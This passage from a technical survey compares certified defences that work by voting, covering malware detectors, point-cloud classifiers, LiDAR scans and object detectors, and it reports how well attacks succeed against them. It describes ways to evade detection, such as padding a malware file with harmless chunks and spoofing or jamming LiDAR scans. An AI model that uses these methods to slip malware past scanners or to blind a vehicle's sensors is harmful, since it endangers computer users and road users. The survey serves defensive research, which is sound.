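The RS-Del paper adapted the white-box attacks to its smoothed classifier, because a count of votes has no useful gradient. The adapted attacks average the base classifier's probabilities over the copies instead of counting its votes. They also delete elements after MalConv has converted the bytes into vectors, which gives the same reduced copies but lets the gradient reach every byte of the file. The table gives the attack success rates.

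| Attack | MalConv, Sleipnir2 | RS-Del, Sleipnir2 | MalConv, VTFeed | RS-Del, VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced code, white-box | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Slack space, white-box | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| DOS header, black-box | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Header fields, black-box | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Displaced code, black-box | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| GAMMA, black-box | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

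Huang and colleagues report that four of the six attacks had their lowest success rate against RS-Del. One of these, the DOS header attack, never fooled MalConv either. On Sleipnir2, the header-field attack fooled MalConv on only three files and black-box displacement on four. White-box displacement is therefore the only attack against which RS-Del made a large improvement on both datasets, of 17 and 20 percentage points. Huang and colleagues knew of no earlier defence against this attack, which still fooled RS-Del on more than half of the files.

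Smoothing helped against the slack-space attack and GAMMA on one dataset but hurt on the other. Huang and colleagues suggest that these attacks change so much of the file that they overwhelm the evidence that it is malicious.

Random deletion does little to prevent that, because on average it removes the same fraction of the added content as of the original file. If an attacker adds 2.1 MB of harmless content to a 500 KB program, the new content makes up about 81% of the file and about 81% of an average reduced copy, whatever the deletion rate.

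Huang and colleagues optimised attacks against ordinary MalConv and then submitted the altered files to RS-Del. White-box displacement succeeded on at most 0.4% of files and the slack-space attack on at most 2.9%, probably because deletion breaks up finely tuned byte patterns. GAMMA, whose payload is instead ordinary content from harmless programs, succeeded on 99.6% of the Sleipnir2 files and all of the VTFeed files.

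On Sleipnir2, GAMMA did much better when it ignored the defence and its files were then transferred to RS-Del (99.6%) than when it targeted RS-Del directly (54.1%). A real attacker could use the transferred files, so 54.1% greatly understates the danger. The direct search must have missed payloads that work, possibly because votes over 100 random copies gave it noisy scores.

### Attacks on DRSM

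Saha and colleagues ran nine attacks on each version of DRSM, using 200 malicious files that the version had detected. For the gradient attacks, they differentiated through the base classifier. They grouped the attacks by how well each fits DRSM's threat model, in which the attacker changes one contiguous block. Except for GAMMA's, the success rates in the table are for white-box attacks.

| Attack | Fit to the threat model | MalConv | DRSM-4 | DRSM-8 | DRSM-12 | DRSM-24 |
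|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended bytes | Full | 82.5% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Part of the DOS header | Full | 16.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Whole DOS header | Full | 49.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Extended DOS header | Full (partial in the paper's final version) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Slack space | Partial | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
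| Header fields | Partial | 26.5% | 10.0% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| GAMMA | Partial | 24.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Displaced code | None | 89.5% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Equivalent instructions | None | 18.0% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Whether an attack fits the certificate's threat model is a poor predictor of how well it worked. DRSM-8 stopped GAMMA almost completely but missed 41.5% of files after edits to the DOS header, even though those edits lie in a single small block. The number of windows matters more. With 16 or more windows, no attack succeeded on more than 5.5% of files, though clean accuracy fell to between 90.2% and 93.3%.

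File length may explain part of this pattern. If padding windows cast no votes, a 300 KB program has one vote in DRSM-4, and an attacker only has to switch that vote to evade detection. The same program has four votes in DRSM-24, and the attacker has to switch three of them because a tie counts as malicious.

DRSM's certificate does not cover the two attacks that rewrite code throughout the file, because they fall outside its threat model. Saha and colleagues suggest that these attacks did badly because the altered bytes were spread across different windows and had little effect on each. However, the displacement attack could change only 1% of the file's size, and a higher limit might have let it change the classification of more windows.

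Saha and colleagues also attacked the version of MalConv whose final layer cannot count any pattern as evidence that a file is harmless. With GAMMA, 45.5% of files evaded detection, compared with 24% for ordinary MalConv. Edits to existing header bytes succeeded on 54% to 58.5% of files. These results show that the restriction does not prevent evasion, and appended bytes later evaded this design too.

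### Attacks on small chunks

Gibert and colleagues attacked 500 malicious files with a genetic algorithm, which randomly alters a set of candidate payloads and keeps those that lower the detector's score. Their combined attack inserts 4,096 bytes after the headers, enlarges the gaps between sections, adds five sections of harmless content and appends 10,000 bytes.

The next table gives the share of malicious files that each detector still caught, with MalConv as the base classifier and 512-byte chunks. The last column gives the share certified against payloads of the same sizes. These certified figures rely on the published insertion theorem, which leaves out a few votes, so the true figures may be slightly lower.

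| Attack | MalConv | RS-Del as configured | Chunk voting, measured | Chunk voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% | – |
| 10,000 bytes in slack space and overlay | 85.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| GAMMA, 10 sections | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Code caves | 22.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Combined | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

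For the first three attacks, the certified share is within three percentage points of the measured share. Apart from the missing votes, this means that another attack with the same payload sizes could do only slightly better. RS-Del's tests don't show this, because its certificate covers only the smallest edits.

Chunk voting helped much less with the version of MalConv2 tested, which resisted these attacks fairly well without a defence. With 2,048-byte chunks, it caught 83.0% of files after the combined attack, compared with 81.0% without chunk voting. After the GAMMA attack, it caught 93.0%, slightly below the undefended network's 93.8%, but using 512-byte chunks raised detection to 94.6%. For AvastConv, chunk voting raised detection after the combined attack from 31.2% to 79.2%.

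GAMMA's payloads were also small in this test. The certificate can cover only payloads shorter than the file, so a certified share of 93.4% means that nearly all of them met that limit.

An attacker can defeat the vote without gradients or search by adding a payload at least as long as the file. The attacker copies chunks from ordinary software until they outnumber the original chunks, which takes about 200 KB for a 200 KB program.

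### The deletion rate in the comparison with RS-Del

Gibert and colleagues conclude that chunk voting clearly outperforms randomized smoothing. However, they state that their version of RS-Del removed each byte with a probability of 3%, "as in their original papers". Huang and colleagues deleted between 90% and 99.9% of bytes, and in their attack tests they deleted 97%, keeping 3%.

At a deletion rate of 3%, a byte that the attacker changes survives in 97% of the copies, so the certified radius is zero even if the vote is unanimous.

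The reported running times suggest that the 3% figure is not a mislabelled share of bytes kept. On an ordinary processor, AvastConv took 0.054 seconds to classify one complete file, so 20 complete files would take about 1.1 seconds. RS-Del with AvastConv and 20 copies took slightly longer, at 1.28 seconds.

If each copy had kept only 3% of the file, classifying all 20 would have taken about 0.03 seconds. Making the copies would have added at most 0.27 seconds, the total time RS-Del needed with MalConv. Unless the software padded the copies back to their original length, the base classifier was reading almost complete files. The times for the MalConv2 version show the same pattern.

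The comparison therefore probably provides little evidence about RS-Del at the deletion rates that Huang and colleagues certified. It shows that light random deletion protects poorly against payloads of several thousand bytes. The other randomized defence masked 20% of bytes, which also gives a certified radius of zero because each altered byte stays visible in 80% of the copies.

Correcting the rate would not bring the attacks within RS-Del's certificate, because the smallest payload Gibert and colleagues tried was 1,024 bytes. But it could change the measured results in either direction, as Huang and colleagues' figures for GAMMA and the slack-space attack show.

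### How strong the attacks were

Several of these attacks were weak, which makes the robustness measured against them less convincing. Gibert and colleagues tried roughly 500 payloads per file (10 candidates over 50 steps) to choose up to 10,000 bytes, and they acknowledge that this works less well than following the gradient. Their 10,000-byte payload hid about 10% of the files that undefended MalConv had detected. Saha and colleagues' gradient attack hid 82.5% by appending about as many bytes.

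The combined attack's results also suggest a poor search. Undefended MalConv caught 33.0% of files after the combined attack but only 22.2% after the code-cave attack, even though the combined attack includes most of the separate manipulations and should do at least as much damage as any of them.

Gradient attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Saha and colleagues ran most of theirs for only 10 iterations. They noticed that appending failed on some files to which the model assigned a malware probability of exactly 1. The gradient is almost zero at such an output, so the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker can often avoid this by using the gradient of the score that the network computes before converting it to a probability. The low attack success rates against DRSM may therefore partly reflect stalled attacks.

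The same attack's success rate can also vary greatly between studies. GAMMA hid 24% of files from undefended MalConv in tests by Saha et al., about 72% in tests by Gibert et al. and 99.2% in tests by Huang et al. on Sleipnir2. Saha et al. let the attacker see only the final label, while the others also revealed the scores. A low success rate against a defence is weak evidence that the defence works if the same attack barely succeeds without it.

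The certificates do not depend on how well an attack searches, so these doubts apply only to the measured results.

### A benchmark of 30 detectors

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same 2017 data and compared them under the same conditions. They tested robustness on 5,000 malicious files with three attacks: rewriting the DOS header, inserting content after the headers, and adding up to 50 sections with GAMMA.

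The robustness score is the average detection rate across all edit sizes, up to the largest that any attack produced. A score of 1 means the detector caught every altered file. The table gives results for three undefended detectors and for the chunk-voting and RS-Del versions of two of them. BBDnn is a neural network that reads only the first 100 KB of a file. The running times are calculated from the benchmark's speed scores.

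| Detector | F1, 2017 test files | F1, files from 2019 to 2022 | Robustness score | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| BBDnn, chunk voting | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| BBDnn, RS-Del | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| MalConv, chunk voting | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
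| MalConv, RS-Del | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.7 |

Both defences lowered the robustness scores of both networks, even though the defences faced an easier test. Attacking the smoothed detectors directly would have taken too much computation, so Ponte and colleagues tried only files optimised against other detectors. An attack designed for the smoothed detectors could do more damage. The defences helped two weaker networks. For example, chunk voting raised AvastConv's score from 0.01 to 0.19.

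These results conflict with Gibert and colleagues' finding that chunk voting greatly improves MalConv. Much of the difference probably comes from the score, which gives every byte of edit size equal weight. Payloads of several megabytes therefore dominate it, and no certificate covers payloads that large. A detector could withstand every payload up to 10,000 bytes and barely raise its score. The score shows how detectors fare against attackers who can make a file much longer, but it doesn't test the certificates within their range.

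BBDnn's high score also depends on the choice of attacks. Ponte and colleagues point out that most of GAMMA's added sections may lie beyond the 100 KB that the network reads. Their insertion after the headers was only about 4 KB long. An attacker who inserted 100 KB there could push the whole program beyond what the network reads.

### False alarms, packed files, ageing and cost

Malicious files are rare on most computers, so even a small false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose a computer has 10 malicious files and 100,000 harmless ones. At Huang and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 0.5%, RS-Del would detect about nine of the malicious files and wrongly flag about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

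Chunk voting appears to raise more false alarms. Gibert and colleagues' MalConv with 512-byte chunks was 96.1% accurate on the test set and caught 96.8% of the 500 malicious files. If the test set contains about as many harmless files as malicious ones, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%, or almost 5,000 false alarms on the same computer. The same estimate for undefended MalConv is below 1%. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that chunk voting resists attacks partly because it is more likely to label any file malicious.

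Designers could require more votes before flagging a file, but this would shrink the certificates. In the 1 MB example with 90% malicious votes, the detector still flags the file if an attacker switches up to 782 chunks. If it required 60% of the votes instead of half, that limit would fall to 586.

Ponte and colleagues set the undefended detectors to a false-alarm rate of 1% but left the smoothed ones at a simple majority, arguing that changing their output might interfere with the certificate. Adjusting the threshold of the base classifier instead, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids this problem because their proof holds for any base classifier.

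Packed programs remain largely untested in the benchmark because Ponte and colleagues excluded them from the robustness tests, where the attacks might have corrupted them. Yet nearly half of the malicious files in Demetrio and colleagues' sample were packed. Packed programs may be especially hard to classify by chunk voting, since compressed or encrypted content looks much like random bytes and a single chunk of it contains few clues.

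Newer files reduced the detectors' accuracy far more than smoothing did. All seven detectors in the benchmark table lost at least 0.2 in F1 on files from 2019 to 2022, and undefended MalConv fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Ponte and colleagues dated the files by their internal timestamps, which malware authors can forge, so the figures for particular periods are uncertain. A certificate does not make an outdated detector's label correct, so certified accuracy on older files is a poor guide to certified accuracy on current ones.

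At the speeds Gibert and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor, checking 100,000 files would take about 1.5 hours with chunk voting and about 40 hours with RS-Del using 100 copies of each file, excluding the time to compute any certificates.

Ponte and colleagues omitted RS-Del's certificates because each file would need about 4,000 more copies. A smaller sample would often be enough. If 100 separate copies all agree, the vote share is at least 97% with 95% confidence. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, that gives a certified radius of 126 bytes, compared with 137 for 4,000 unanimous copies.

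## Point clouds: sampling points and splitting them into groups

Voting methods are easier to analyse on point clouds than on program files, because an added point does not shift the others. Liu and colleagues' PointGuard classifies random subsets of the points, while the later PointCert splits the points into separate groups. Both can certify changes to a larger share of the input than RS-Del can. But researchers have tested them on single objects, and laser attacks on real scanners alter far more points than either method can certify.

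### Point clouds and the attacks on them

Each point in a cloud has three coordinates and sometimes a colour or brightness. Researchers can sample a cloud from a computer model or measure one on the road with a LiDAR scanner. As *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains, the scanner fires laser pulses in many fixed directions and calculates each distance from the time the light takes to return.

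The usual base classifier is PointNet, a neural network that applies the same calculation to every point and then keeps the highest value of each feature across the whole cloud, so the order of the points does not affect the result. As in MalConv, though, one extreme value anywhere in the input can have a large effect. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) found that adding or modifying one point out of 10,000 substantially reduced the accuracy of an undefended network.

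Liu and colleagues distinguish four attacks: adding points, deleting points, modifying points, and combining all three, which they call a perturbation attack. Modifying a point means replacing it with one any distance away. Some published attacks add small ball-shaped clusters of points. Others delete the critical points, whose removal changes the result most.

The size of an attack is the number of points in the larger of the original and modified clouds minus the number they share. Deleting 30 points and adding 30 elsewhere therefore counts as 30 modifications, not 60.

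### PointGuard and the overlap between two clouds

PointGuard classifies many random subsets of *k* points from a cloud of *n* and returns the most frequent label. Liu and colleagues train the base classifier on subsets of the same size, which greatly improves the certificates.

Suppose the altered cloud has *t* points, *s* of which are also in the original. The original has C(*n*, *k*) equally likely subsets, the altered cloud has C(*t*, *k*), and C(*s*, *k*) subsets occur in both. The base classifier gives each shared subset the same label before and after the attack.

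The proof then assumes the worst about the rest. Every original subset that contains a lost point voted for the winning label, and every altered subset that contains a new point votes for the runner-up. If the original vote shares are *p* for the winner and *q* for the runner-up, the winner still has at least *p* · C(*n*, *k*) − C(*n*, *k*) + C(*s*, *k*) subsets. The runner-up has at most *q* · C(*n*, *k*) + C(*t*, *k*) − C(*s*, *k*). The winner stays ahead if

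*p* − *q* > 1 + [C(*t*, *k*) − 2 · C(*s*, *k*)] / C(*n*, *k*).

For modifications, *t* equals *n* and *s* equals *n* − *r*, which gives the 2Δ condition from ablation. The table covers the case that Liu and colleagues tested, with 2,048 points in each cloud and 16 in each subset. The last column assumes that all 10,000 sampled subsets get the same label, with α = 0.0001.

| Attack on *r* points | Lead required | Lead required for *r* = 30 | Largest certifiable *r* |
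|---|---|---|---|
| Modification, or any mixture | 2 − 2 · C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) | 0.42 | 86 |
| Addition | C(*n* + *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) − 1 | 0.26 | 90 |
| Deletion | 1 − C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) | 0.21 | About 630 |

If 30 points are modified, a random subset contains none of them with probability 0.79. A label with 75% of the votes, against 25% for the runner-up, has a lead of 0.50, which is enough to certify it.

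Deletion is the weakest attack because every subset of the remaining points was already a subset of the original cloud. If the classifier gives every 16-point subset of the original the same label, deleting points cannot change the result as long as at least 16 remain. The limit of about 630 comes from sampling, since 10,000 matching votes cannot rule out a few subsets with a different label.

Liu and colleagues also use the Neyman-Pearson lemma to prove that no larger radius is possible without assumptions about the base classifier. The lemma requires the ratio between a subset's probabilities under the original and altered clouds. This ratio is simple to find because each subset belongs to only one cloud or to both, and the ratio is the same for every shared subset. A base classifier can therefore behave exactly as the worst case assumes.

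In RS-Del, the ratio varies between copies because many different deletions can leave the same bytes. A point's coordinates identify it, even in a small subset.

### PointCert and its separate groups

PointCert produces a deterministic certificate. It writes each point's coordinates as text and applies MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a number that looks random. The remainder after dividing this number by *m* determines which of *m* groups the point joins. The base classifier labels each non-empty group, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

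This resembles chunk voting on files, but each group is a sparse sample of the whole object instead of one fragment of it. Zhang and colleagues split clouds of 10,000 points into 400 groups, an average of 25 points per group.

An added or deleted point changes only its own group. A modified point can change two, because its new coordinates produce a new hash: it leaves one group and usually joins another. Each changed group can reduce the winner's lead by two votes. If the lead is *L*, the certified radius is therefore

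- *L*/2 for an attacker who only adds or only deletes points, and
- *L*/4 for an attacker who modifies points or mixes edits,

rounded down in each case. PointCert breaks ties by a fixed order of the labels, and *L* is one smaller if that order favours the rival.

For example, if 300 groups vote "chair" and 60 vote "table", the lead of 240 certifies the label against up to 120 added points or 60 modified ones. If 400 groups vote unanimously, the limits are 200 and 100. An attacker can compute MD5 and choose coordinates that put new points in any group, but these limits already account for that.

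Zhang and colleagues argue that probabilistic certificates are inadequate for safety-critical systems that classify objects constantly. With α = 0.001, up to one certificate in 1,000 could be wrong, and a scanner making ten scans a second reaches 1,000 scans in under two minutes. But PointGuard can reduce this risk by lowering α, which reduces the lower bound on the winning label's share only slightly. With 10,000 unanimous votes and 40 possible labels, lowering α from one in 10,000 to one in a billion reduces the bound from 0.9987 to 0.9976.

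### Who trains the classifier, and how to complete sparse groups

A network trained on complete objects does poorly on groups of about 25 points. Zhang and colleagues compare three ways to address this when a company supplies the base classifier and a customer runs PointCert.

Certified accuracy is lowest when the company trains on complete clouds and the customer applies PointCert directly. It is highest when the company trains on the same kind of sparse groups PointCert produces. A customer who cannot ask for this can add a completion network, which predicts the full cloud from a sparse group before the base classifier labels it. This option's certified accuracy falls between the other two.

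An ordinary completion network is trained to place its points close to those of the real object. Zhang and colleagues also penalise it when the base classifier mislabels the completed shape. A small penalty raised certified accuracy, but a large one produced shapes that no longer resembled the object. Customers who can only query the base classifier can train an imitation of it and use the imitation to train the completion network. This worked about as well as using the base classifier itself.

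The proof stays the same because the completion network and the classifier together count as one base classifier. One added point may distort the whole completed shape, but only for the group that contains it.

### Certified accuracy of the two methods

The main results come from ModelNet40, a set of computer models of 40 kinds of object, with 2,468 test clouds. Liu and colleagues also used ScanNet, a set of scans of indoor scenes, and Zhang and colleagues also used ScanObjectNN, a set of scans of real objects. The table gives results for ModelNet40 with PointNet as the base classifier.

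| Method and setting | Points per cloud | Attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard, 16 points kept | 2,048 | 30 modified | 69.7% |
| PointGuard, 16 points kept | 2,048 | 50 deleted | 73.4% |
| PointGuard, 16 points kept | 2,048 | 100 deleted | 64.3% |
| PointGuard, 16 points kept | 2,048 | 150 deleted | 53.5% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2,048 | 30 modified | 0% |
| PointCert, 400 groups | 10,000 | 50 altered in any way | 79% |
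| PointGuard, 256 points kept | 10,000 | 50 altered in any way | 0% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 10,000 | 50 modified | 0% |

PointGuard's clean accuracy was slightly below that of the undefended network, whose accuracy fell to 0% when an existing attack modified 30 points. For deletions, Liu and colleagues compared PointGuard with DUP-Net, a defence that discards outlying points but provides no certificate. DUP-Net's accuracy was 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% when one published attack deleted 50, 100 and 150 points. PointGuard guarantees an accuracy only three to four percentage points lower against every possible deletion of the same size.

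In the comparison with PointCert, PointGuard scores 0% at 50 modifications because it keeps only 256 of 10,000 points. At that setting, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 26 modifications, so no base classifier could have scored higher. Zhang and colleagues chose 256 to give both methods similar clean accuracy, which is a reasonable basis for comparison but doesn't show how many modifications PointGuard can certify with smaller samples.

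If PointGuard kept 16 points per subset, its limit on the same clouds would be 423 modifications, compared with 100 for PointCert. If PointNet recognised 16-point subsets of these denser clouds as well as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests, PointGuard would certify about 70% of the clouds against 146 modifications. Zhang and colleagues confirm that very small subsets tolerate more altered points, but with much lower accuracy on unaltered clouds. PointCert is the better choice when a few dozen points are altered, but PointGuard may be better when a few hundred are.

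PointGuard also did better than PointCert when Zhang and colleagues' attacks deleted thousands of points. PointGuard's subsets always contain *k* points, while PointCert's groups become too sparse to recognise.

### Small shifts of every point

Gaussian smoothing scored 0% because the test was a poor match for it. A modified point can move anywhere in a cube 2 units wide, so it can travel up to 3.46 units. With Liu and colleagues' noise level of 0.5, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 1.5, so the method cannot certify robustness to a single freely moved point.

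The same radius does cover an attack that moves all 2,048 points by up to 0.033 units each. PointGuard and PointCert offer no protection against it. The attack changes every random subset that PointGuard samples. In PointCert, even a tiny shift gives a point a new hash, so nearly all the points change groups.

These shifts matter because they can preserve an object's shape, which makes them hard to notice. *3D-ANC* (2025) reports that one of several shape-preserving attacks on ModelNet40 reduced an undefended network to 2.5% accuracy. None of the eight uncertified defences tested against that attack kept accuracy above 41.9%.

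Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, also use voting to certify predictions against small shifts of the points. They link each point to its nearest neighbours and apply a version of the Fourier transform to the resulting network. Low frequencies describe the overall shape and high frequencies describe the fine detail. The method samples overlapping slices of points with similar dominant frequencies, classifies each slice and takes a majority vote.

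The slices are meant to change only gradually under a small shift. Even if every slice keeps the same points, the votes can change because those points have moved, so a valid proof must also bound how the base classifier responds to the movement. PointGuard and PointCert avoid this problem because most of their subsets or groups stay exactly the same when the attack alters few points.

Zhou and colleagues object that Gaussian smoothing is unreliable for point clouds because a slight shift can change the result of preprocessing steps such as outlier removal. This objection fails if the noise is added before the preprocessing. The preprocessing is then part of the base classifier, and Cohen and colleagues' proof holds for any base classifier as long as the number of input points is fixed.

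### How many points a laser attack can alter

An attacker can make a LiDAR scanner record false distances by firing a laser at it. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) put the number of points an attacker could reliably inject at 60. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, report that attacks grew from injecting about 10 points in 2017 to about 200 in 2020, and they injected more than 6,000 with improved equipment.

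To inject a chosen shape, the attacker has to know when the scanner will measure each direction. Many newer scanners randomise this timing. Sato and colleagues tested nine models and could inject chosen shapes into only one, an older model.

Removing points is easier because the attacker doesn't have to match the scanner's timing. The attacker fires rapid pulses at the scanner, which drown out the real reflections. This erased more than 5,000 points in an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars. Some scanners resist by checking the interval between pulses, but a later attack overcame that check.

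Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe that attack in a 2025 conference paper, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. On three commercial scanners, the attack removed over 96% of the points in a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. The researchers also injected at least 1,000 points into the scans of a car driving at 60 km/h, using equipment that can aim at a car 110 metres away. In another test, a vehicle running the driving software Autoware.ai crashed into a mock car that the attack had hidden.

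These attacks change far more points than the certificates cover. PointGuard's limit of 86 to 90 points and PointCert's of 100 to 200 would cover the injections of 2017 and 2019, but an injection of 1,000 points is at least five times the largest limit. Removing 96% of a 2,048-point object deletes about 1,970 points, three times as many as PointGuard can certify for deletion.

Injected points can also count as modifications, because a false return often replaces the real one from the same beam. The smaller radius therefore applies when the classifier receives a whole scan. If it receives only the points within one object's outline, the same false return may count as an addition.

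Filtering the cloud before classification may not help either. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) finds that false points from rapid-pulse jamming are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud. It tries to recover the scene from the scanner's full light signal instead.

### Single objects and street scenes

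Each benchmark cloud contains one object with thousands of points. A scan of a car on the road may contain only a few hundred. If PointCert split 200 points into 400 groups, about 240 groups would be empty and most of the others would contain a single point, which gives no information about shape.

Applying the vote to the whole scan instead can leave the base classifier with too few points from each object to detect it. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulates attacks on street scans from Waymo, the driverless-car company, and models the company's scanner as 64 beams in 2,651 directions, which allows about 170,000 points. PointGuard could certify a scan of this size against 1,000 modified points if it kept no more than 117 points in each copy. A car with 500 points would then contribute, on average, about one point for every three copies.

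The task also differs, because a benchmark classifier receives an object already separated from its surroundings, while a driving system has to find the objects first. Having to find objects also complicates certificates for camera-based detection.

*ATLAS* tests nine recent detectors, none of which has a certificate. When the simulated attack placed a phantom car of 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed spot on the road, the detectors detected it in 32% to 54% of cases. Removing every point in a 20-degree sector hid a real car in 94% to 100% of cases. The one detector that also used a camera detected 37% of the phantoms and missed every car in the removal attack, so adding a second sensor does not necessarily protect the system.

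Detectors that scored higher on ordinary street scans generally handled removal better but were easier to fool with phantoms. Developers commonly add training examples by pasting cars from one scan into another, and the researchers suspect this teaches detectors to accept cars that an attacker injects in much the same way.

Evidence about current detectors is still limited. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) notes that very few studies have attacked LiDAR-only detectors and that those studies cover older models.

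### Certificates for several sensors

A system that combines a camera with a laser scanner needs a certificate for attacks on both. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, sample from each sensor's data separately. They keep *k*₁ of *n*₁ elements from one sensor and *k*₂ of *n*₂ from the other, and the base classifier labels the combination. If the attacker modifies *r*₁ and *r*₂ elements, the share of copies that can change is

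Δ = 1 − [C(*n*₁ − *r*₁, *k*₁) / C(*n*₁, *k*₁)] · [C(*n*₂ − *r*₂, *k*₂) / C(*n*₂, *k*₂)],

and a lead of more than 2Δ certifies the prediction, as before. The proof also covers added and deleted elements.

Separate sampling lets the designer keep less data from the sensor that is easier to attack. Wang and colleagues found that this improved the certificates when the attacker could alter more of one input than the other. If an attacker can reach only the laser scanner, the system could use the whole camera image and a small sample of the laser data, but it would then depend on how well the base classifier works from the camera alone.

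The MMCert paper compares its method with ordinary ablation, which samples from all the data pooled together. One test used videos of people expressing emotions, each with 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames. With eight frames altered in each input, MMCert certified correct predictions for over 40% of the videos, while ordinary ablation certified none.

Part of this gap comes from the small sample of 100 copies. At the chosen settings, ablation needs a vote share of about 96%. Even 100 unanimous votes can't establish a share that high, so ablation would have scored zero with any base classifier. MMCert needs about 89%, which 100 unanimous votes are just enough to establish. A larger sample would have made the comparison fairer.

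In the other test, which is closer to driving, the system uses a street photograph and a depth image from a laser scanner to mark which pixels of the photograph show open road. MMCert certifies each pixel's label separately, with a statistical correction that limits the chance that any certificate in the image is wrong. It then uses the certified pixels to calculate the minimum accuracy of the labels across the whole image under attack.

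Each image has 465,750 pixels, and MMCert keeps 9,000 from the photograph and 1,000 from the depth image. Even if every possible copy agreed on a pixel's label, the certificate would cover only about 30 altered pixels in each image, or about 320 if the attacker altered the depth image alone. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems with several sensors against semantic attacks, which change something meaningful in the scene, such as a car's angle. Its guarantee therefore does not cover arbitrary false points from a laser.

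## Object detection: certifying that an object is not hidden

An object detector returns a list of labelled boxes and leaves out any box whose confidence score is below a threshold. Most work on patches certifies only that no patch in the picture can make a particular object disappear from this list.

### Why boxes cannot simply vote

Suppose a detector examines 100 reduced copies of a street photograph. It finds a car in 60 of them, but each box is slightly different, and some cover only the bonnet because the rest of the car is missing from that copy. It finds no car in the other 40. No two lists of detections are identical, so no list can win a majority. Even with a rule for matching boxes, a proof would need to define what counts as finding the car.

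The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If one box of 100 by 100 pixels is shifted 50 pixels sideways from another of the same size, they share 5,000 of the 15,000 pixels they cover, so their IoU is one third. Benchmarks commonly count a box as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the object's true box exceeds 0.5. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A lower confidence threshold raises recall but returns more incorrect boxes, so papers summarise precision and recall together with average precision (AP), the mean precision across different levels of recall.

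In a hiding attack, the attacker uses a patch to make the detector miss an object. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, focus on this attack because a self-driving car can still brake if it mistakes a car for a pedestrian, but will not if it detects nothing. They measure defences by certified recall, the share of real objects for which a proof rules out every hiding attack within the threat model. The attacker may choose the patch's colours freely and place it anywhere within an allowed set of positions. Patches placed away from the object matter too, because detectors also respond to an object's surroundings.

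### DetectorGuard and its alerts

DetectorGuard pairs an ordinary detector with a second network that predicts only whether each part of the image contains any object. Each feature in this network depends on a square of 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch affects few features. The network also discards negative evidence, so the most a patch can do to hide an object is reduce the features it affects to zero. To certify that an object can't be hidden, DetectorGuard sets those features to zero for every patch position and checks whether enough evidence of the object remains.

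If the second network finds a cluster of evidence that none of the detector's boxes explains, DetectorGuard raises an alert instead of returning the boxes. For a certified object, it either finds part of the object or raises an alert. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control back to the driver after an alert. But an attacker can trigger false alerts, because nothing limits how much evidence a patch can create for an object that isn't there.

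### How ObjectSeeker masks a patch it cannot locate

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) drops the second network and the alerts. It runs an ordinary detector, without retraining, on many masked copies of the image and requires no information about the patch's size, shape or position.

It draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones. For each line it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side of the line masked, which gives 120 copies. If a line misses the patch, exactly one of its two copies has the patch completely masked.

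For example, an image 620 pixels square might have lines every 20 pixels and a patch 62 pixels square, which is 1% of the image. If the patch starts at column 310, it ends just before column 372. The line at column 300 gives a copy that keeps everything to the left of the patch except a strip 10 pixels wide. The line at column 380 gives a copy that keeps everything to the right except a strip 8 pixels wide. Only the lines at 320, 340 and 360 cut through the patch, so the other 27 vertical lines each give one clean copy.

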